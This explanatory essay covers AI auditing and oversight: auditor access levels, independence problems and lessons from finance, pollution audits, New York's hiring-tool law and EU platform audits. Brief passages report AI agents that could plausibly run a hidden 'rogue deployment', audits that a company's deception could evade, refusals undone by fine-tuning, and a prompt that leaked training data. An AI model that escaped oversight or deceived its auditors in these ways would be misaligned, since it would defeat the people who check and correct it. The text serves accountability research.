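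They also raise a difficulty that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish, such as a test that shows how a model can help make a pathogen. SAFA might therefore have to keep some of its most important work secret from the public it is meant to reassure.

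### Better than nothing?

Kahn ends his criticism of the FINRA model by conceding that it might be the closest thing to regulation the United States will get under the current administration. That is the best argument for SAFA. Congress is not about to create an AI agency, models are improving every few months, and somebody has to decide what counts as a decent safety test. A common form for reporting incidents would be useful next year even if the body that wrote it proved timid about everything else. A future regulator could also take over SAFA's tests and staff instead of starting from nothing.

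Sceptics think the planned standards authority might make a real regulator less likely. 李 quotes someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to respond to worries about risk. Stan reports that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The mixed record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, partly supports the sceptics.

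Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, takes a middle position that seems right. Kahn quotes him as saying that he understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but that it needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis offered part of such a roadmap in his July essay, where he wrote that the tests should become compulsory once they worked, but he gave no date and didn't say who would decide that they worked. The reports about SAFA don't mention any plan to make its standards compulsory.

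A state could give SAFA's reporting rules legal force before Washington does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. If California's officials adopted SAFA's rules, a company that ignored them would be breaking the law. The officials could also write stronger rules without the founders' approval if SAFA's were too weak.

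## What an independent AI audit checks and the access it needs

The leading American developers have until the end of December 2026 to arrange outside evaluation under their accord with the White House. The evaluator could be a team that works in the company's offices and can read its internal records, or a consultant who spends a week questioning a chatbot. The consultant might find a dangerous answer but could not discover that the company had skipped a test it promised to run.

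### What makes a check an audit

An audit has five parts. The first two are a subject, such as one version of a system or one company's security practices, and written criteria that the subject can meet or fail. The auditor then gathers evidence beyond the company's own account and gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria. The fifth part is a reader, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator, who is entitled to rely on that opinion. The auditor writes the opinion for that reader and has to answer for careless work.

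In November, the model-testing group METR gave what accountants call a "qualified" opinion, meaning one with stated reservations, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that a simple pass would have hidden.

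Other kinds of check lack one or more of these parts. An internal review may use the same tests, but the reviewers answer to managers who want to release the product. A red-team exercise, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, is very good at finding flaws. But twenty successful attacks could mean a weak system or a skilled team, and without criteria nobody can say whether twenty is too many. A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, makes models easy to compare. But it doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a particular use, and a developer can raise the score by training the model on the questions. An auditor can use all of these as evidence.

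### The steps of an audit

To audit the hate speech filter that may wrongly remove more posts in African American English than in other dialects, an auditor and the social network that runs it first agree on the scope: the filter's current version, for American posts over three months. A badly chosen scope can make an accurate audit misleading. The most detailed proposal for AI auditing so far is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026 by a large group led by AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper uses the term "abstraction error" for being right about the part examined and wrong about the whole. For example, if the network runs a harsher filter on comments and the scope leaves it out, a clean result will reassure people about a filter that nobody checked.

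Next, the auditor sets the criteria. She might require that neither group's rate of wrongful removals exceed the other's by more than a quarter. She should write the criteria down before she sees any results, or she could pick whichever measure gives the answer she expected. No detailed and widely accepted criteria exist yet for the most advanced general-purpose models, so auditors have to assemble them from laws, technical standards and the companies' own promises.

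Then she draws a sample. At the earlier example's rates of 2% and 1%, a sample of 200 posts from each group would contain about four wrongful removals in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She needs about 2,300 posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. The sample has to include posts the filter removed, which only the company has.

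She also runs her own tests, such as submitting pairs of posts that mean the same thing in the two dialects. The company shouldn't see these posts in advance or keep them afterwards, because it could adjust the filter to pass them without fixing anything else. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting marked items in the test material so that auditors can later tell whether a company has trained a model on it.

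Records and interviews help explain the results. A release checklist may show that someone tested the filter for bias against dialects, and an interview may reveal that the tester had only one afternoon to do it. If the company withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

The company then sees her draft findings. It can correct factual errors and add evidence, but it can't rewrite the conclusion, and she records its objections. It may also repair the filter and ask her to test it again. The full report goes to the company's directors and sometimes to a regulator. The public gets a shorter version, which should still state the audit's scope, the conclusion, the reasons for it and how confident the auditor is.

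A week later, the company may change how readily the filter removes a post, and the 2,300-post samples would no longer reflect how it works. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, carry out a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for day-to-day changes in behaviour. A certificate would lapse after any material change. People who work on AI auditing haven't yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

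### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the standard case that questioning a model is not enough, and distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to her queries | That a failure exists, and how common it is among the cases tested | Whether there are failures she didn't think to look for, and what causes them |
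| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | The same, with a more efficient search for failures | Most causes |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, and the ability to train it further | Hidden abilities, resistance to the strongest attacks, and some causes | What the company knew and decided |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Where a problem came from and how the company responded | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also test it |

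An auditor who finds a bad answer has proved that the failure exists. But a model can receive more different inputs than anyone could ever try, so even a million queries without a bad answer don't prove that the model has no failures.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to flatter a user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for a pattern. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If she finds no difference, she has much better evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

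White-box access matters even more for dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains. Several research teams have undone a model's refusals by training it on a small number of new examples, and someone who stole the weights could do the same. An auditor who can only ask the model questions may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

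*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, the weakest kind, which lets auditors query the system. Queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any type of model, and carry less risk of leaking the company's secrets. This is compatible with Casper's argument, because an audit can need more than the minimum. How much access it needs depends on the claim being tested. Paired test posts could show that a filter treats two dialects differently, but no number of queries could rule out a model's hidden ability to help make a weapon.

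### Ten models tested from outside

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by Meta's Oversight Board, shows how much outsiders can learn from queries alone. Researchers tested ten commercial language models from six developers in March. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

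The researchers put seven requests to each model about each target, and repeated every request five times. Two requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified or joked about violence. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The researchers obtained 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses. Software sorted these into refusals and answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

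On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, against 14% for the permissive ones. The rate was 45% for China and 9% for the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The margin of error is wide, from 2.8 to 27, but even its lower end is well above 1, which would mean no difference. Refusal rates for requests for opinions and for violent material did not differ significantly between restrictive and permissive places.

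The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the critical requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second, while Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group. The published figures for the Gemini and DeepSeek models differ between the text and a table, apparently because of swapped labels, so they shouldn't be used to rank those models.

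The study could not show why the gap exists. It may come from the models' training data or from later safety training. Developers may also have restricted some topics deliberately. Countries with harsh speech laws are also dangerous places to protest, so a model might be responding to the danger rather than the law. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which suggests that speech laws aren't the whole explanation.

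Asking the models for their reasons doesn't help. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against the Saudi crown prince on the grounds that it couldn't criticise any specific political leader, but it made every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles.

An auditor with more access could separate these explanations. If the gap appeared after the first stage of training, the data would be the likely source. If it appeared only after safety training, the auditor would examine the examples and instructions the company used in that stage. Correspondence and interviews might show whether a government had asked for restrictions. The Oversight Board had none of this access, and it made no finding against any developer. It tested the underlying models without the cloud providers' optional filters, so the results don't show exactly what people see in a chatbot app. But it needed nobody's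 permission to run the tests, and it found a pattern that the developers had not disclosed to their users.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What could escape it | Estimated cost |
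|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some model internals, full safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
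| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, and any record or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

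At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company tells her. At AAL-2 she repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They had in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

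The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could find, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company could easily obscure this distinction by advertising its level without the findings. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain business from the scheme. Still, the scale would make it harder to present three weeks of queries as a full inspection.

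### What evaluators could see in 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as any customer, but a few got much more during 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. This access let METR assess a risk that nobody could have assessed by testing public products. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without people knowing.

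In September Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about releases and talk to employees. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. By mid-October six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

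Other evaluations were much more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak reasoning in it but not facts it leaves out.

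METR had far better access for its next assessment, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning, which matters here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

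### Secrets, security, cost and delay

Companies limit access and publication partly to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate, since a detail about training methods could be very valuable to a rival. But a company could also use this control to hide something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell why the information was removed.

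Other industries let outsiders see secrets without spreading them. When two competitors plan a merger, a "clean team" can study confidential data in a secure room without passing it to the people who set prices. An AI company could likewise have auditors work on its premises and its computers. Casper and colleagues also describe systems that let auditors run almost any test on a model through the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Engineers have tried a system of this kind with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

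Auditors who work in secure rooms still need rules on what they may publish. Disclosure in stages could help. The auditor would see everything, directors and regulators would get the full report, and the public would get the conclusions and a description of what was left out. Redactions could also expire, since a training method valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. An independent mediator could rule on disputed passages so that the company doesn't have the final say.

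Some evidence supports the security objection. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The incidents are a good reason to keep model weights and confidential files on the developer's own computers, but a weaker reason to keep auditors out altogether. Many Anthropic employees already see the company's unredacted risk reports, and Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because developers constantly recruit each other's researchers.

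A $1 million audit is a trivial expense for the largest developers, which can sell $20 billion a year, though it could burden a small company, as SAFA's tests might. In the earlier example of a company tempted to skip its tests, better detection added $40 million to the expected loss from cheating. An audit costs far less than that, and an honest company can use it to prove that its commitments are sincere.

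Delay is a more serious problem. If an audit began only after a model was finished and took three months, the company could lose its lead. Evaluators already working inside the company can start during training, which leaves less to do before release. Between releases, they can review matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a launch. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so the arrangement needs protections for their independence as well as good access.

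### Researchers who test without an invitation

Outside researchers discover many of the known flaws in AI systems. They usually have no contract with the developer and may have to break its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to produce harmful output. The company can close their accounts or threaten to sue under computer misuse laws. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of movie scenes, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

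In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies would also either let an outside body, such as a university, vet applicants or offer an independent appeal against bans. Researchers need both promises because, even when they are safe from lawsuits, they can't finish a study if their account is closed. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

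*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds a reporting scheme. Researchers would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports of any serious flaw, including bias or dangerous advice, not just the security bugs that many already pay people to report. A shared centre would pass each report to other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

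In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal some of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. They had the experience to handle a dangerous finding, but a teacher or nurse who finds a flaw by chance may not know whom to tell.

Criminals might call themselves researchers, so the protection should depend on what people do, such as reporting a flaw privately first and taking no more data than they need to prove it. Brundage and colleagues likewise want safe harbours to apply only to auditors who follow established good practice, and to leave no gap in liability for harm.

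A safe harbour protects people who can already use a system, but it doesn't give anyone else access. If a company sells face recognition only to police departments, an independent researcher can't open an account to test it for the kind of error that put Angela Lipps in jail.

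## Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by an AI developer may lose a client if her findings embarrass the developer, while a researcher who tests its chatbot uninvited may lose an account. If the auditor's firm expects a fee of $1 million a year for the next five years, a damning report could cost it several million dollars, while a mild one would cost it nothing unless somebody checked her work.

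In the earlier example of a company tempted to skip its safety tests, a 0.6 chance of discovery was enough to make its promise credible. Suppose an auditor with good access has a 0.6 chance of finding the breach but would report only half the breaches she finds. The chance of discovery drops to 0.3 and the expected loss to $30 million, so the company again gains by breaking its promise.

The best-known case in financial auditing is Enron, an American energy trader that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen also collapsed, and Congress then restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit and created a body to oversee auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

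Credit rating agencies have the same problem, as the mortgage bonds of 2008 showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so an auditor may bias her findings in the client's favor without meaning to.

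### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues then tested whether changing who picks and pays the auditor changes what the auditor reports. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

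The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

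The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
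- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but still plausible.

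| Particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so it's unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. The gap between 39% and 14% shows that the reform didn't end false reporting.

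Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

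The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can top up a fixed fee with a bribe if nobody re-measures its pollution. Back-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins customers, and an assigned auditor will skip the work if the fee doesn't cover it. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for its effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

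### From chimneys to AI models

A pollution reading has an agreed unit, a legal limit and a standard method, so a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and show that the first reading was wrong. Some AI audits are nearly as easy to repeat. Another auditor with the same records can recalculate how often a filter wrongly removes posts in each of two dialects.

An opinion that a model's catastrophic risk is low is much harder to back-check. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, which could happen without either being dishonest or careless. In such cases, a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor would reward the conventional answer even when it was wrong. Back-checks of the most advanced models should therefore focus on the facts behind an opinion, such as whether the company ran a test, whether the result can be reproduced,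 and whether the company released the same model it tested.

Random assignment also works better when there are more audit firms. Gujarat had 42 in the first year of the experiment, too many for one plant to court. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, so a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment would suit hiring software better, since thousands of employers use it and many more people can test it than can test a frontier model.

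The plants in Gujarat also risked penalties if auditors reported honestly. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of them. Better auditors would have less effect on an AI developer that faces no penalty for failing an audit.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI tools when its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have the tools tested every year by an independent auditor, which the employer chooses and pays. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

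The audit compares how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and race. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) sent 155 students to look for the audits in the autumn of 2023. The students posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which hire Cornell University graduates. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit.

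Nobody outside those employers can tell whether about 95% of them were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and the interview and CV 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and applicants can't see the weights.

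Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or used no tool at all. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also had a good reason not to publish their audits. A rejected applicant could use an audit with a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day per violation. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. The published audits therefore probably make the tools on the market look fairer than they are.

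Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, though nearly all companies on the list use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The researchers also found that missing data could hide a problem. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a comfortable 0.9. If another 50 women left the question about sex blank and only ten of them advanced, the true ratio is about 0.73.

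Assigning auditors at random would not have fixed most of this, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover it never needs an auditor. A better rule would make every employer above a certain size declare in a public register which hiring tools it uses and how, and let the city decide which need an audit.

The city's own checking was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city consumer agency's first two years of enforcing the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some of them concerned whether the auditor was independent, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,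 NYC Promises Improvements*.

The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few, probably because applicants can't see which tools an employer uses. It told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but, citing limited resources, declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Without such a search, the agency has little basis for judging how many employers comply.

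Connecticut's newer law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about hiring tools but not to audit them, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias. That gives employers some reason to test, whereas New York's law gives them a reason to hide the results. An employer that is sued can still choose which tests to show the court, at least until the other side demands the rest.

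### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The audits cover, among other things, the AI systems that recommend posts and target advertisements. The European Commission decides which platforms are large enough, so a platform can't declare itself exempt as a New York employer can. But the platform selects its own auditor and, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), pays for the audit.

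The Digital Services Act tries to limit the conflict of interest through rules on auditors' expertise, other business with the platform and long relationships with one client, which Zornetta (2026) describes in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and must be replaced after ten years. Even so, three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. Many of the auditing firms already had business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*.

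In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that auditors often judged platforms by the platforms' own definitions. Under its contract for the Facebook audit, EY would not give opinions on what the law means. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, for example. Campaigners complained that this choice did not last on Facebook and Instagram, but EY didn't raise the problem. Several auditors also stated that they gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or worked, although these are a large part of what worries the public.

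An auditor who admits uncertainty could hurt the platform that hired them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors passed its system for telling children from adults, writing that it had "reasonable accuracy" but giving no figures. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users typed in. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence about every change to its recommendation system, and gave it a negative conclusion. The paper covers only the public versions of the audits, so the confidential ones may contain better evidence. But a platform that compares the public reports could reasonably decide to hire a less candid auditor next time.

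X, formerly Twitter, changed auditors after a critical report. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give a platform negative opinions on how it managed risks to society. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second year. BDO followed an accountancy industry group's advice to give no opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which included the ones FTI had criticised. The act allows a change of auditor, and X may have had reasons other than the critical report.

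Auditors who withhold an opinion during an investigation say the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. So the public gets no independent opinion on the practices that most concern the regulator.

These auditors do report failures, however. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers the second year, 83% of platforms received a negative opinion overall, and 43% failed the duty to tell people promptly about a decision on their complaint and how to challenge it. But a single failure can make the overall opinion negative, and auditors gave a negative opinion on only 6% of individual obligations, down from 11% the year before. The platforms may have improved, or the auditors may have become more lenient. The researchers in Gujarat could separate these explanations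 because someone repeated the measurements. Nobody does that for the European audits, and KPMG, which compiled the figures, is one of the auditors.

### What would make auditors more independent

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the auditor | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | The body needs legal powers and a choice of good auditors |
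| An industry levy pays the fee | The auditor doesn't depend on one client's goodwill | Companies can press for a smaller levy or pay her on the side |
| Rotation | Auditor and client have less time to grow close | The company may still choose the successor |
| A ban on consulting for the same client | The auditor has less money at stake | She can still lose the audit itself |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't sell opinions | A qualified auditor can still be lenient |
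| Auditor liability | Careless or false opinions become costly | Auditors may say as little as possible |
| Back-checks | Somebody may catch a false report | They work only for what a second team can measure |

Gujarat had accreditation, rotation and the threat of losing a licence before the experiment began, and auditors still misreported on a large scale. Those safeguards are worth having, but they let plants choose and pay their own auditors. Rotation can even make matters worse if it gives a company a respectable excuse to drop a critical auditor. Giving the auditor a fixed term during which the company can't dismiss it, and having someone else choose the successor, would avoid that.

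A ban on consulting for audit clients would have removed more than half of what Andersen earned from Enron. Such a ban is harder to apply in AI, where the conflict of interest may not involve the audited company's money. Accenture, which Anthropic has chosen to work on its embedded evaluations, earns much of its income by helping other businesses adopt AI, and it might not want to alarm them. Even an evaluator that charges no fee depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and could lose that access after a harsh report. Rules on independence therefore have to protect evaluators' access as well as their payment.

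Britain has a version of public assignment. Under its Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform at the platform's expense. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the report is meant to help Ofcom investigate a possible breach or understand a service's risks. The expert therefore works, in effect, for the regulator. But Ofcom gets these reports only when it decides to ask for them, so they can't replace a yearly audit.

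Companies object that an outsider might assign them an auditor who doesn't understand their systems or can't keep information confidential. This worry is reasonable for frontier models. A public body could address it by drawing up a short list of qualified, security-cleared teams and choosing among them at random. The company could object to a team for a stated conflict of interest, but not for being strict in an earlier audit.

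The money is easier to arrange. A levy of 0.02% of annual sales would raise $4 million a year from a developer with sales of $20 billion, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a high-assurance audit to cost. The law should fix the rate for several years so that companies can't cut the budget after a bad report. Without waiting for Congress, SAFA could write into its members' contracts that auditors are assigned to developers and paid from pooled fees. If it only certifies auditors, as its founders plan, developers will still be able to choose the most lenient one.

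An auditor should be liable for inventing results or claiming to have run tests she skipped, but not for an honest judgement that turns out to be wrong. If she can be sued whenever a regulator later disagrees with her, she will do what the European auditors did and give no opinion.

All these remedies require more auditors than now exist, and each independence rule shrinks the pool further. If six firms can audit a frontier model, but two consult for the developer and a third has just finished its term, only three remain. Developers also hire from the same small group of specialists and can usually pay more. Governments have begun to encourage the profession. In June 2026, for example, Britain launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, a professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

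In the meantime, a regulator could save the scarcest specialists for the hardest questions. Checking whether a company ran its promised tests or published its hiring audit takes care and a right to see the records, but not expertise in how neural networks work internally. Better pay would also help. When Duflo and colleagues offered auditors in Gujarat a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of honest work, more volunteered than the experiment could use. Those auditors were already certified, though, whereas training someone to examine a frontier model takes years.

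## What a complaint mechanism needs in order to work

A complaint mechanism lets an affected person have a decision or harm examined without going to court. It works only if the person gets notice that AI played a part, reasons for the result, and a reviewer with the power to change it. Many job applicants in New York City, for example, can't complain about hiring software because they don't know that an employer used it. An applicant who does find out still needs to know why the software ranked her low, or she can only say that the result felt unfair. Even a valid complaint won't help her if the reviewer can't change the result.

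### Notice, reasons and human review

European Union law gives people limited rights to notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it, or the person explicitly agrees. The company must tell the person that the decision is automated and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases, the person can also present their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

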